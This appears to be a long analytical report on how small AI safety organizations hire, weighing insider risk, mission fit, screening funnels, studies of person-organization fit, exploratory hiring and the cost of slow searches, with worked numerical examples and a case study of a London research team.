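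The table assumes that only mis-hires cause breaches, which the METR case gives reason to doubt. If suitable people were just as likely to cause one, at 1 in 100, a $10 million breach would raise the bar to 73%. Choosing better researchers wouldn't reduce that risk, so the organization would do better to give fewer people access to sensitive material. If the loss were limited to $1 million, the bar would fall back to 59%.

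Limiting access is also RAND's main advice. In 2024 it said that reducing the number of people authorized to access a model's weights was a critical way to reduce insider risk, and its 2026 study made compartmentalization the central principle for protecting ideas. Limiting access protects against careless employees, disloyal employees and impostors, and the organization doesn't have to identify them when hiring.

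Restricting who can see what will slow down a team of six, because its members often need to know what the others are doing. Withholding access also can't protect a group from someone whose job requires it, such as the one person who runs its computer systems and can open everything, or an evaluator who works alone inside an AI company. An organization has good reason to check identity and past conduct closely when filling such a post, and to leave it empty for longer than it would a junior researcher's.

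## How does screening for mission fit and trustworthiness narrow the pool?

Checks on identity and past conduct exclude very few honest applicants. Small safety organizations also want people who share their aims and know the field, and those requirements exclude far more. People in the field often call all of this "alignment," a word they also use for making AI systems do what people intend. When the word describes a job candidate, it can mean any of four qualities.

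### Four meanings of alignment

| Quality | How an employer can test it | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Mission fit: agreeing with the organization's aims and understanding the risks it works on | Ask candidates to explain in their own words why the work matters, and look for career choices that cost them something | Leaders, grantmakers and anyone who sets priorities |
| Context: knowing the field's organizations, research and disagreements | Ask for a critique of the organization's plans, or discuss a current dispute | Field-builders, program managers and research leads |
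| Integrity: being honest and keeping commitments | Ask former managers about specific events, and verify the candidate's history | Anyone who handles money, secrets or other people's careers |
| Community familiarity: knowing the people, events and jargon | Ask about conferences, programs and vocabulary | People who recruit or organize within that community |

Candidates may have some of the qualities an organization wants and lack others. A health official who is alarmed about AI may not know which organizations work on what. An engineer at an AI company may know the research thoroughly but think the worries about AI are exaggerated. Someone who has attended AI safety conferences for years may use the right terms but get little done. One commenter in effective altruism warned that employers sometimes confuse people who say they care about the mission with people who sincerely try to do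 their jobs well.

Jobs differ in how much knowledge of the field they require. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek divides operations work into "hard" posts, such as finance and legal work, and "soft" posts, such as program management. Organizations can typically fill the hard posts from outside the field, but the soft ones usually need someone who understands it. In small organizations almost every operations job requires some familiarity with the field, presumably because one person does both kinds of work. Field-builders need the most knowledge of the field, since they decide whom to train or which groups to recommend to donors. Zurek thinks even a junior field-builder needs a broad network, so familiarity with the community is a real qualification for these jobs.

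Employers who say they need someone they can trust may mean competence rather than honesty. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018), where "EA" stands for effective altruism, 80,000 Hours wrote that many projects don't give new staff high-stakes tasks until after a long period of training and mentoring. Even someone who usually performs well can make a serious mistake through inexperience, and a clean record or a strong belief in the mission wouldn't reassure an employer about that risk.

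Integrity is also hard to judge by asking candidates about it. In the study of toxic workers, people later fired for misconduct had been more likely to claim that everyone should always follow the rules. A former manager who can describe what the candidate did when a project failed should be a better source.

### How 500 applicants become three

Suppose 500 people apply to manage a fellowship. One in ten has the skills, which leaves 50. One in five of those fits the mission, which leaves ten. Three in ten of those have enough context to start without much help, which leaves three. An integrity check that 95% of people pass would hardly change the result.

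Three qualified applicants is an average, and with the same proportions, about one hiring round in 20 would attract nobody who met all three requirements. If only 100 people applied, more than half of rounds would have no such applicant. An organization can therefore receive 100 applications and leave the post empty without rejecting anyone who met all its requirements.

The result also depends on how the qualities go together.

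| | Have the skills | Also have mission fit | Also have enough context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 10 | 3 |
| Committed people are twice as likely to have context | 50 | 10 | 6 |
| Skilled people are half as likely to have mission fit | 50 | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| The employer teaches context after hiring | 50 | 10 | Not required |

Both correlations in the table are plausible. People who worry about AI risk tend to read about it, so commitment and context should often go together. People who have spent 15 years becoming excellent managers elsewhere have had less reason to think about AI, so skill and commitment may not often go together. Nobody appears to have measured either correlation among real applicants. Zurek reports, from anecdotes, that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Several strict requirements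 in a row would produce this result.

The example so far assumes that the employer can see who has which quality, but mission fit and context are hard to judge. Suppose the test for each one passes 70% of the people who have it and 20% of those who don't, and that one in ten of the 40 skilled but uncommitted applicants has enough context. On average, four or five people will pass both tests, and only one or two of them will meet all the requirements. The employer will have rejected about half of its three ideal candidates, and about two thirds of the people on its shortlist will fail to meet at least one requirement.

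If the employer dropped the context requirement and taught the new hire the field, it could choose from ten people instead of three. Suppose it picks the best performer in a structured interview with a validity of .42, and skilled applicants' abilities follow a bell curve. Its hire would then perform, on average, at about the 64th percentile of skilled applicants when choosing from three people and about the 74th when choosing from ten. Dropping the requirement makes sense only if that gain is worth more than the time it takes to teach someone the field.

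### Why employers want people who share their aims

In 2018, 80,000 Hours explained that some of the organizations it had surveyed held unconventional moral views or reasoned in unconventional ways, so they couldn't rely on common sense to keep a new colleague aligned with the team. It thought this could "unfortunately" force them to turn away people who looked suitable on paper.

A communications manager at an ordinary charity can assume that more press coverage is nearly always better. If that manager joins a safety group, the new employer may want to keep a finding quiet because it could help someone build a more dangerous system. A manager who shares that worry will recognize such findings without help, but one who doesn't will need a rule for each case or a colleague to check every announcement.

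Hiring for mission fit may also save mentoring time. A commenter under 80,000 Hours' post suggested that operations staff who share an organization's values need less close management than able professionals from outside, and thought people underrated this advantage. At the earlier rate of $625 an hour, an outsider who needed one extra hour of a senior person's time each week would cost an extra $30,000 a year, which is a lot for a junior post. But the commenter attributed the advantage to what values-aligned staff know about the community, the mission and the wider field. An outsider can learn much of that, so the extra cost should shrink over time.

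Another reason to screen for mission fit is that the organizations that spoke to BlueDot can't match the salaries at big technology companies, so they look for people with motives beyond money. They don't insist on years of experience in AI safety, which few people have, and will accept a record of excellent work on similar projects elsewhere. But they want candidates to have thought seriously enough about AI risk to say why it matters from their own perspective, and ideally to have made career choices that reflect that thinking.

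Low pay does some of the screening by itself. One donor wrote that it was reassuring when a charity's staff could clearly earn more elsewhere, because such staff were less likely to mislead donors about the value of their work. Someone from an AI policy group replied that the group had paid far below private-sector rates for essentially that reason. But willingness to take low pay depends on savings as well as commitment. In the 2026 interviews with candidates and employers, three candidates said they could afford the move into AI safety but knew others who couldn't.

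Employers also worry about what people will do after they leave. Training someone in AI research makes that person more useful to companies whose work the organization may oppose. The founding of Mechanize by former Epoch staff is a public example. A person who once ran a small field-building group said that an employer may have to limit the promotion of someone hired without mission fit, which could be awkward for both. Even then, another organization may see AI safety experience on the person's CV and hire them for a job that requires judgment about the mission. The former manager thought this would not be a problem with an accountant who only ever wanted to be an accountant.

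There is little evidence on how often trained people leave. According to Zurek, MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. The figure doesn't show how many of the others now do work that MATS would oppose. Zurek expects programs that admit many people without strong mission fit to lose more people. He adds that such programs can also make more difference, because a deeply committed applicant might have found a way into the field anyway.

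### When the questions measure something else

These reasons for screening all concern commitment or knowledge. But in the 2026 interviews, five of the seven people on the employers' side independently described values questions that depended on which events candidates had attended, which programs they had completed and whether they used the community's vocabulary. These mainly reflect time spent in the community. A student who had been to three conferences could pass such a test without much conviction, and a civil servant who has just decided that AI risk is the most important problem in the world could fail it.

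In the earlier example, ten of the 50 skilled applicants have mission fit, and three of those ten have enough context. If the question about mission fit actually tests vocabulary, perhaps only those three will pass. The employer will then conclude that only three of the 50 care about its mission, when ten do. Offering to teach context won't help, because the seven who need it will already have been rejected.

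An earlier round of interviews with senior staff at AI safety organizations found the same problem. Some employers put mission fit first because they believed they could teach context but not conviction. Others put professional skill first and argued that anyone who applies for a job at these salaries has already shown commitment. The interviewers suspected that some employers mistook a lack of context for a lack of commitment. Nobody had systematically tested which group made better hires.

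Even committed candidates may be passed over if employers treat work history as proof of commitment. A manager with nine years' experience building teams had heard of final hiring rounds in effective altruism where the "wildcard" was an established member of the movement who had never worked for one of its organizations. This is hearsay, but an employer that saw such a person as a risk would have even more doubts about someone from a bank or a government department.

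Candidates respond by adjusting how they present themselves. Nine candidates in the 2026 interviews said they didn't know which signals mattered. One described their experience differently depending on whether an organization seemed to care more about alignment or competence. Another got advice to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. That candidate pointed out that people that self-directed might not be looking for a job at all.

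As candidates learn the expected answers, employers will find it harder to tell sincere answers from rehearsed ones, so they could rely more on choices that require a sacrifice. At least three people in the 2026 interviews had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to enter the field, and it is hard to see why someone would do that just to appear committed. BlueDot says organizations see its free 30-hour course as a strong sign of motivation. Finishing it shows some interest, but a curious person might do so without wanting to change careers.

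Employers may also misjudge the experience that outsiders bring. Several people in AI safety told a candidate with over 20 years in public health, mostly in government, that former officials are too rigid and bound by rules. The candidate replied that public health staff constantly act on new problems with too little information. A product manager with about 15 years' experience found that some organizations couldn't think of any use for those skills. These are candidates' accounts, and an employer might have had other reasons for doubt, but the remark about officials concerned a whole profession rather than one person's record.

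Hiring people who think alike may have another drawback. The manager who described the wildcard argued that colleagues who share the same assumptions would find it hard to notice when those assumptions are wrong, and wanted someone on staff who would challenge the plan. An outside adviser could do some of this, but would know less about the organization and have less time to argue for changes.

### Committed juniors and experienced outsiders

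The trade-off between experience and commitment to the mission is hardest in senior operations jobs, such as head of operations or chief of staff. Zurek writes that organizations usually want both, but that most of the available candidates are either committed but junior or senior but uncommitted. She calls this evidence anecdotal. Without a good head of operations, a group may be unable to take on more researchers.

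An employer that must choose between professional experience and knowledge of AI safety should consider which one a new hire could gain sooner. Several of the senior staff in the earlier round of interviews thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks for most operations and management jobs, whereas professional judgment takes years to develop. One organization reported that a senior person it hired to handle its relations with institutions, who had no AI safety experience, learned what was needed within weeks and made the organization much more effective. A commenter on the published findings doubted that this would usually work without a lot of individual mentoring.

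They may have had different jobs in mind, since deciding which researchers to fund requires far more knowledge of AI than negotiating office leases does. Even if teaching someone about AI took 60 hours of a senior person's time, at $625 an hour it would cost $37,500, about a seventh of the $272,000 at which leaders in effective altruism valued filling a junior post. A group with enough money might still be unable to do the teaching if its senior staff had no spare time.

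Choosing a committed junior candidate has drawbacks too. One organization let people without an operations background run its operations, then had to correct their work and train them. At another, researchers had become managers out of a sense of duty and were learning to manage on the job.

Experience on a CV is weak evidence of good judgment. Insurance Journal (2019) reported on a review of more than 80 workplace studies by Van Iddekinge and his colleagues. The review covered years of work, number of jobs held and how closely past work matched the new job. Employers preferred applicants with similar experience, but Van Iddekinge said the measures they used were generally not valid. This weakens the case for the experienced outsider, though the studies only concern experience that an employer can measure from a CV. A senior candidate who does very well on a realistic work test has given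 better evidence of good judgment than a CV provides.

The effective altruism movement's record with outside experts is mixed. Someone who wanted an umbrella charity for the movement's projects to hire more of them listed the major problems the charity had run into, and noted whether outside experts had helped. They expected the list to support their case, but found about as many examples against it as for it. A second person who tried the same exercise also got mixed results. Neither published the details. A commenter noted that if the charity had brought in experts only after a problem arose, those experts had to work within a system insiders had already built, so their results would be weak evidence of how they'd have done from the start.

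In lower-level operations jobs, employers seem to have done well with outsiders. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* lists successful hiring from outside the movement as one reason people in the movement were talking less about a shortage of operations staff. Another person in operations said recent hiring rounds had drawn large numbers of well-qualified outsiders, whose experience was relevant to 90% of the daily work. People who have worked at other nonprofits may be a middle option between insiders and outsiders. The person with the most direct hiring experience in the earlier round of interviews thought such work was the best sign of a good operations hire, because these people already know about grant cycles and legal obligations.

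Disagreement is sharper over strategy. The head of one organization faced decisions such as whether to hire junior or senior researchers, whom its research was for, and whether to encourage people to work at weekends. In his experience, people who lacked context often had strong opinions on these questions that made little sense once one knew more. An outsider in a senior post would have to accept being overruled quite often. He had nevertheless argued for hiring senior operations staff who had read relatively little of the community's writing, so he was not asking for fluency in its jargon.

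The manager who favored outsiders replied that they could help with questions like weekend work because they had seen its effects on staff in several workplaces. A third commenter reconciled the two views, arguing that to decide about weekends, an organization needs to know what it is trying to achieve, what it would sacrifice for it, and how the policy will affect its staff over time. Knowledge of the organization's goals and knowledge of the policy's effects can come from different people, provided each respects what the other knows. On that view, a team of eight needs some people with deep context, but its head of operations can still be acquiring it.

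### Does fit predict performance?

The nearest thing to mission fit that psychologists have studied at length is "person-organization fit", the match between an employee's values and the employer's. *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) pooled 36 sets of results on job performance and estimated a correlation with fit of only .15. For turnover, it pooled eight sets and estimated .24.

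*A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes* (Hoffman and Woehr, 2006) estimated a higher correlation of .28 between fit and how well people perform their main tasks. Both figures are well below the .42 for structured interviews.

A rough calculation from these numbers suggests that a strict screen for fit makes little difference to how well the person hired performs. If an employer gives all 50 skilled applicants a structured interview and hires the top scorer, that person would perform, on average, at about the 83rd percentile of the group. If it first keeps only the ten with the best fit and hires the top scorer among them, the hire would be at about the 80th percentile if fit has a correlation of .15 with performance, and at about the 85th if the correlation is .28. The calculation assumes bell curves and no connection between fit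 and interview scores.

The case for screening is somewhat stronger for retaining staff. If half of all staff leave within a few years, a correlation of .24 implies that about 40% of those with above-average fit would leave, compared with about 60% of the rest. This difference matters much more when a research group has spent a year of a mentor's spare time on someone than when a new person can learn the job in a week.

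*Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) reviewed 172 studies of how several kinds of fit, including fit with a job, a team and a supervisor, relate to attitudes, performance, strain and length of stay. The relationships were consistent across workplaces, with nearly all of the estimated ranges for the true correlations excluding zero, but they could still be weak.

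How researchers measure fit also affects what an employer can learn from these studies. QIC-WD's *Employee Fit*, a guide from an American center that works on child welfare staffing, explains that the simplest method is to ask people how well they think they fit. Other methods compare separate ratings of the person and the workplace, from the same employee or from different sources. An employee may report a good fit partly because the job is going well, which would exaggerate how much fit contributes to success. An applicant who wants the job also has a reason to claim a good fit.

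Sharing an employer's general values is also different from believing that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. That belief might affect performance more than shared values do, particularly in jobs with little supervision. It might also prevent harms that don't appear in performance ratings, such as taking an organization's ideas to a company it opposes. Safety organizations could test this by rating each new hire's mission fit at the start and comparing the ratings with the person's later performance and conduct. Small organizations would have to pool their records, because reliably detecting a correlation of .15 would take about 350 hires, more than most of them will ever make.

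## Are small safety organizations too cautious by their own measure?

A small safety organization exists to reduce the risks from AI, and many of its staff believe they have only a few years to do so. Its hiring is too cautious by that measure if a lower bar or a shorter search would give it more useful work in the time it thinks it has. Neither the frustration of applicants nor the harm done by bad hires is enough to show whether this is the case.

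### Bounded losses and open-ended gains

One person who has hired in effective altruism made the basic case for taking more chances. Many organizations this person respected were very risk-averse, with good reason, but they could see the harm a bad hire did and not what a rejected candidate would have achieved. As in Lazear's theory, the benefits of a great hire can also keep growing for years, while dismissal ends the losses from a bad one. The author suspected, but wasn't certain, that this had made some of their own past decisions more cautious.

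The replies focused on the last step. One commenter said everything depends on how soon the employer lets a bad hire go, and mentioned a relative's organization where one had stayed for decades. The commenter's own employer could dismiss people after two or three months, so it took chances on candidates with warning signs. One of them had a history of disruptive arguments outside work and became one of its best people. The commenter would not have taken that risk without the option of quick dismissal. This is a single success, and people remember such successes better than the gambles that ended after three months. Another reply noted that leaders often avoid firing people, so the loss is limited only if the leader is willing to fire someone.

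Another commenter objected that in some jobs, like the bookkeeper's in the earlier comparison with research, a competent person already delivers nearly all the possible value, so there is little to gain from a gamble. If so, an organization that is equally cautious about every post is probably too cautious about some and not cautious enough about others.

### Why a bar that is too high stays too high

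Employers see when a hire goes badly, but they rarely learn that someone they rejected would have done well. An organization whose hiring bar is too low will therefore find out and raise it. If the bar is too high, everyone it hires does well, which looks like proof of good judgment. Over the years, an organization has many occasions to raise its bar and hardly any to lower it.

Suppose a group never hires candidates with a certain kind of background because it believes they succeed 40% of the time, when the true rate is 70%. It can't discover the mistake from its own records, however long it keeps them. If it hired one such person a year for five years, it would have a 53% chance of seeing at least four succeed, compared with 9% if the rate really were 40%. If at least four did succeed, a group that had initially thought the two rates equally likely could be about 86% sure that the true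 rate was 70%. But the test would take five years, and if the rate really were 40%, the group could expect to make about three mis-hires.

Psychologists who study hiring also have difficulty measuring how many good people an employer misses. They would need the employer to hire a random half of its applicants, which none is likely to agree to do. A year later, they would compare the hires it would normally have rejected with the rest.

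An easier method is to keep a list of rejected finalists and look them up after two years. AI safety is a small field, so it should be possible to find out what many of them went on to do. If several have done excellent work at similar organizations, the hiring bar may be too high. The results are biased, though, because a rejected finalist may have done well elsewhere because another group had a mentor to spare, and the decision to reject someone will look correct if that person gave up on the field after being rejected.

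### Choosing candidates in order to learn

Economists and computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several machines can keep playing the one that has paid best so far (exploitation) or try one that might pay better (exploration). *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) applies the idea to the first stage of hiring, where a recruiter decides from a résumé whom to interview.

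Their data came from a Fortune 500 company that received 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analysis between January 2016 and April 2019. Its recruiters rejected 95% of applicants without an interview, and 90% of interviews didn't lead to a hire.

The researchers built two algorithms. The first estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and chose the applicants with the highest estimates. The second, an exploring algorithm, chose applicants by the highest chance that was consistent with the data. For example, two applicants might each have an estimated chance of 10%. The company has interviewed hundreds of people like the first, so the true chance is probably between 8% and 12%. It has interviewed hardly anybody like the second, so the true chance could be anywhere from 2% to 25%. The exploring algorithm picks the second applicant, and the result of that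 interview improves its later estimates.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Share who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with exploration | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms did far better than the recruiters. The exploring algorithm's gain was slightly smaller, but it chose many more people from groups the company rarely interviewed. When Li and colleagues simulated changes in the quality of applicants, it also adapted better.

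The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. The strict recruiters turned away more people, but the applicants they shortlisted did no better afterwards than those the lenient recruiters shortlisted.

The company never used the algorithms to choose applicants, and it had interviewed only some of the people they would have chosen. The researchers estimated how the others would have done from the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. They also measured quality by whether the company hired someone, so an algorithm could score well by learning what the interviewers liked, even if they liked the wrong things. For the few hires with performance ratings, the algorithms' scores seemed to predict ratings and promotions better than a model of the recruiters' choices did, but Li and colleagues treat this as only suggestive.

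A team that makes three hires a year can't train an algorithm, and each experiment takes up a much larger share of its capacity. Whether it should explore depends on how many later decisions will benefit. Suppose its usual candidates succeed 55% of the time. The team knows little about former civil servants. Their success rate could be 30% or 70%, with equal probability, so its best estimate is 50%. Hiring one instead of a usual candidate lowers the chance of success by five percentage points. If the civil servant does well, the estimate for the next one rises to 58%, and the team should switch to hiring civil servants. If not, it should go back to its usual candidates. Since success and failure are equally likely, the experiment raises the chance of success for each later hire by an average of 1.5 points. After four more hires, the total expected gain exceeds the initial five-point loss.

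At three hires a year, that takes less than two years if the team can tell fairly quickly how the first civil servant is doing. At one hire a year, it takes four years, which is longer than many groups can plan ahead. Larger organizations should therefore explore more than small ones.

Small teams can still explore without spending much time at the stage that Li and colleagues studied. An interview or a short work test takes a few hours, while a bad hire can take hundreds. A team that gives 20 work tests per round could reserve four for people whose backgrounds it finds hard to assess, and compare their scores with the others'. The final hiring bar would stay the same.

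### Do a few people produce most of the value?

Cautious employers and their critics both appeal to the idea that the best workers are worth many times the average. The employers see it as a reason to hold out for someone exceptional, while the critics see it as a reason to take more risks, since one great hire would make up for several failures.

Ball (2025), who had applied for about 25 jobs in effective altruism that year, questioned whether the field was still short of talent in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* Ball argued that most of these jobs were in ordinary functions such as marketing and fundraising, which most applicants could do well enough. An employer might spend a great deal on a full hiring round to find someone only a fraction of a percent better than a person it already knew.

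A commenter answered with figures from the 2024 survey of leaders in effective altruism. The median respondent valued the first-choice candidate at $50,000 more than the second choice for a junior post, and $225,000 more for a senior one. Those gaps were for candidates ranked after a thorough evaluation. Without one, the employer might hire its tenth-best candidate and lose much more. The commenter also guessed that even a slightly worse hire could take up more than 60 extra hours of colleagues' time a year.

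On the survey's averages, the runner-up is worth about a third less than the first choice. Another commenter pointed out that this implies an organization would be just as happy with its first choice working two thirds of the hours as with its second choice working full time, for the same pay. Similarly, a team with three posts would be just as happy hiring only its two best candidates as hiring three people from further down the list. The commenter thought this might be true for some roles but doubted that it was for most.

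The gap of a third in the survey answers could mean that a few people are far better than the rest, or that good candidates are much alike and employing anybody is expensive. If the performance of 500 applicants followed a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best would perform at about 161 and the second-best at about 154, only 4% lower. But leaders may have subtracted the pay and management a hire requires. If that came to 140, the best applicant would add 21 and the runner-up 14, which is a third less.

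An employer also cannot be sure that its first choice is the better candidate. The second commenter compared hiring with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which its designers have refined for decades. The difference between two students' scores on one section, which is scored from 200 to 800, still has a standard error of about 40 to 45 points. Most hiring processes are probably less reliable. If an employer ran the same round five times with different questions, it might get three or four different winners.

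In the earlier example of 500 applicants, the top scorer in a good structured interview had only about a one-in-three chance of being among the best 25. An employer that holds out for a star will therefore often fail to recognize her when she applies, and may confidently hire someone else. If people differ enormously and employers can't tell them apart with tests, working with them is the main way to find out who is exceptional.

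A simple example illustrates how large the differences must be to justify a gamble. Suppose a safe candidate is certain to be competent, and a competent hire is worth 100 to the organization. A variable candidate may turn out excellent, competent or weak, and a weak hire loses the organization 100 before leaving. The table gives the variable candidate's expected value in two jobs, one where an excellent person is worth little more than a competent one and one where they are worth five times as much.

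| Chances of excellent, competent and weak | Excellence worth 120 | Excellence worth 500 | Worth of excellence needed to match the safe candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 40 | 167 | 300 |
| 10%, 60% and 30% | 42 | 80 | 700 |

If the variable candidate has a one-in-three chance of being excellent, the employer should prefer them when an excellent hire is worth more than three times as much as a competent one. If the chance is one in ten, an excellent hire must be worth more than seven times as much. Few administrative jobs have a difference that large, though some research jobs might.

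All four expected values are above zero, however, so hiring the variable candidate is better than leaving the post empty, even in the job where excellence adds little. This would change only if a weak hire lost more than about twice the value a competent one adds. An organization that doesn't believe in star performers can therefore still be wrong to leave a post empty.

### If there is little time

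The strongest challenge to cautious hiring is based on the organizations' own timelines. In the 2026 forum debate about why strong candidates can't find jobs, Nick contrasted AI safety organizations with technology companies during the Covid pandemic. When demand jumped, those companies hired aggressively, trained people who weren't quite ready and accepted more variation in quality. He argued that organizations that really believed they had five to ten years would do the same. Since AI safety organizations don't, an outsider could reasonably conclude that they already have enough staff.

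The comparison is less favorable to fast hiring than it seems, because many of those companies laid off large numbers of people in 2022 and 2023. They also had thousands of managers to spread the newcomers among. But slow hiring still loses time. If a competent person was available at the start of the eight-month hiring process described earlier, the person hired at the end has to be enough better to make up for the delay.

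| How long the work will matter | How much better the later hire must be |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% |
| 5 years | 15% |
| 10 years | 7% |

These figures assume that either person would stay to the end and that nobody does the work in the meantime. An employer that expects ten useful years can easily justify a long search. One that expects only two would have to find someone 50% better to justify it, which is unlikely because good candidates are hard to tell apart.

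People who have hired elsewhere tend to see delay as a greater danger than a bad hire. A commenter who had worked in financial and professional services said that employers there largely saw mis-hires as a cost of doing business and worried more about leaving posts open. A technology professional in the 2026 interviews described the best hiring processes at large companies as very fast, with an immediate offer to the first candidate who met every requirement. That rule fills the post sooner but gives up the chance of finding someone better, and it works only if the requirements are the right ones.

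Animal advocacy, a neighboring field, provides some evidence on how often searches fail. In the discussion of *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, someone from a group that advertises jobs in that field reported on the 3,000 it published from 2021 to 2024. Employers reposted 18% of the roughly 380 jobs that the group classed as high-impact, and 2.5% of the others. A second advertisement can mean that the first search failed or that the new hire soon left, so the figures fit both a shortage of suitable people and excessive caution.

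In the same discussion, Ball wanted employers to skip the open round for many posts and hire someone they already knew to be good. The person from the jobs group replied that a wrong hire can cost three to five times as much as a hiring round. If so, skipping the round is still worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a wrong hire by at least 20 to 33 percentage points, roughly. But three to five times is a low estimate for a wrong hire who drives out a colleague or stays for years. If the cost is ten times that of a round, the threshold falls to ten points.

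Conor Barnes's point that organizations may be unable to absorb more people still applies when time is short, because urgency doesn't increase the number of mentors. Urgency also raises the value of a mentor's hour as much as it raises the value of filling the post, so a struggling hire does more damage. On this view, a short horizon is a reason to search faster and dismiss people sooner, but it doesn't by itself justify a lower hiring bar.

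Nick accepted that growth is hard and asked why organizations with money weren't spending more of it on middle managers, training and help for new staff. Ula Zarosa, who has worked at charities in effective altruism, answered that the movement has few people who know how to manage and expand an organization, and that this expertise is developing too slowly. She added that an organization should grow only while each new hire is a net benefit.

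Another participant, Alex Parry, thought the organizations were partly to blame for the shortage. They say they need experienced managers, but they value experience within the movement so highly that a candidate with two years of it can beat someone who has held jobs with far more responsibility elsewhere. He based this on conversations with mid-career people, and other readers voted his comment down. If he is right, the lack of managers doesn't justify cautious hiring, because caution about outsiders helps cause it. When an organization needs its first good manager in order to grow, leaving that post empty does more harm than leaving any other empty.

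### Bold grants and cautious hires

Some candidates in the 2026 interviews were puzzled that a field so willing to fund uncertain projects was so reluctant to make uncertain hires. One funder, Zabel, has written about both funding and hiring. *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, 2022) describes a team that made grants to bring more people into work on existential risks, including risks from AI. Its grants grew from about $17 million in 2019 to about $60 million in 2021, when the team had four members.

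Looking back at her grants, Zabel counted far more that had produced mediocre results than good ones she had wrongly turned down. She found few serious errors, split about equally between funded grants that had done real harm and rejected ones that looked like big missed opportunities. The candidates wanted employers to act like a funder who accepts many mediocre grants to avoid missing good ones.

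Yet an organization has good reasons to be bolder with grants than with hires. A disappointing grant mostly uses up money, which Zabel thought was plentiful at the time, while a disappointing hire uses up the time of experienced staff, which she thought was scarce. A grant also ends on a set date without anyone having to be fired, and the recipient doesn't sit in the funder's team meetings. A funder with 100 grants can rely on the average result, but a group with three new hires can't. Many of the bold grantmakers and the cautious employers are also different organizations, so the contrast doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is inconsistent.

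Zabel nevertheless wrote that she should have hired more people for her own team sooner, with slightly less confidence that they would fit, and been readier to part ways with those who didn't. She attributed part of her caution to a limited "emotional pain tolerance," which she thought had held her back from riskier hires that might end in unhappiness on both sides. That kind of caution is excessive by the organization's own measure, because it protects the manager's feelings at the expense of the work.

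Someone involved in hiring at several organizations asked how to tell whether they were making the same mistake. Zabel replied that her team had been much more cautious than the average organization in effective altruism, and that she often gave inexperienced founders the opposite advice. Many of them, she said, assumed that once a task was somebody's job, it would get done well. They would give a new person a difficult research question with no plan for training them and no sign that they were talented at it. She thought this was why many projects failed.

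She would hire more aggressively where the upside is large and a shortage of people is holding back something important. It helps if the work is well defined, easy to judge and quick to show results, and if people can learn it elsewhere. She would also want a manager who is experienced, good at the work and emotionally ready to fire someone, laws that make dismissal fairly easy, and a team that can survive a bad few months without lasting harm.

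A typical small research group meets the first condition but fails several of the others, because its research is open-ended and slow to show results, and its founder may never have managed anyone. The same group meets more of the conditions when it hires an accountant. By Zabel's list, a group led by experienced managers who still hire as if they were beginners is most likely to be too cautious.

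Her regret also reflects when she was writing, in March 2022, when money for such projects was growing fast. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation was another funder in the same area, collapsed that November. Redwood Research's chief executive came to the opposite regret about the same period, that his organization had expanded too quickly under inexperienced managers. The two accounts are consistent if the right speed of growth depends on who is available to manage.

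### A team that hired seven researchers at once

An alignment group in London tried hiring quickly in 2026. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (draganover and Robertson, 2026) covers the first four months of the group, which is part of Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit that already ran research programs. The group has eight people and works closely with the UK AI Security Institute. Once it had funding, it set out to hire seven researchers who would all start together, which its founders call highly unusual.

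The group paid 50 applicants about $200 each for a four-hour work test, or about $10,000 in all. Each applicant wrote a research proposal that identified a gap in current AI safety work, explained how to approach it and described how to share the results. The founders graded the proposals without knowing who had written them.

Andrew Draganov, who leads the research and posts as draganover, found the work test and references most informative. He thought those two alone would have measured research ability about as well as the whole process did. The interviews mainly helped him judge whether people would fit in. He was very happy with the result, though he felt he had wasted a lot of time on leads of uneven value.

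The team hired quickly and could still be selective, because it tested 50 applicants for seven places. It saved time by knowing what it wanted to measure, paying for a direct test of it, and filling all the posts from one round.

Hiring in a batch also changes the risk. If each of seven people has an 80% chance of working out, there is an 85% chance that at least five will, so bad hires are unlikely to make the group fail outright. But there is a 79% chance of at least one mis-hire, and Draganov was managing the program as well as leading the research. When he and Robertson wrote, they were advertising for a program manager.

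Few new groups could easily copy this. Arcadia had worked with the institute before, and Erin Robertson, its co-director, had run a research training program for several years. Draganov was in that program when she and her colleagues brought him in to help with the funding application, so they had already seen him work.

Four months is too short to know whether the seven were good hires, and Robertson would not even claim that the team's culture was good. Unlike cautious employers, the group has seven people who took the same anonymous test and started at about the same time. It would learn as much from comparing their scores with their work a year later as from hiring one person a year for seven years, but it still would not know how the 43 or so people it turned away would have done.

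## Does caution that suits one organization cost the wider field?

When the London group hired seven researchers at once, it also helped other employers. It pays for the training and for any mistakes, but in a year or two other organizations will be able to find out which of the seven are good and try to hire them. An organization that counts only its own costs and gains will ignore this benefit when it decides whether to hire someone it is unsure about.

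### Who pays for a trial and who gains from it

As a made-up example, suppose a small research group is considering hiring a researcher with no record in AI safety. In her first year, her salary and her mentor's time would cost the group $100,000 more than her work is worth. There is a 30% chance that she turns out to be excellent, in which case her work in each of the next five years is worth $100,000 more than it costs. Otherwise, she leaves after the first year.

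| How long the group keeps a successful researcher after the first year | Expected gain to the group | Expected gain to later employers | Expected gain to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | +$50,000 | 0 | +$50,000 |
| Two years | −$40,000 | +$90,000 | +$50,000 |
| One year | −$70,000 | +$120,000 | +$50,000 |

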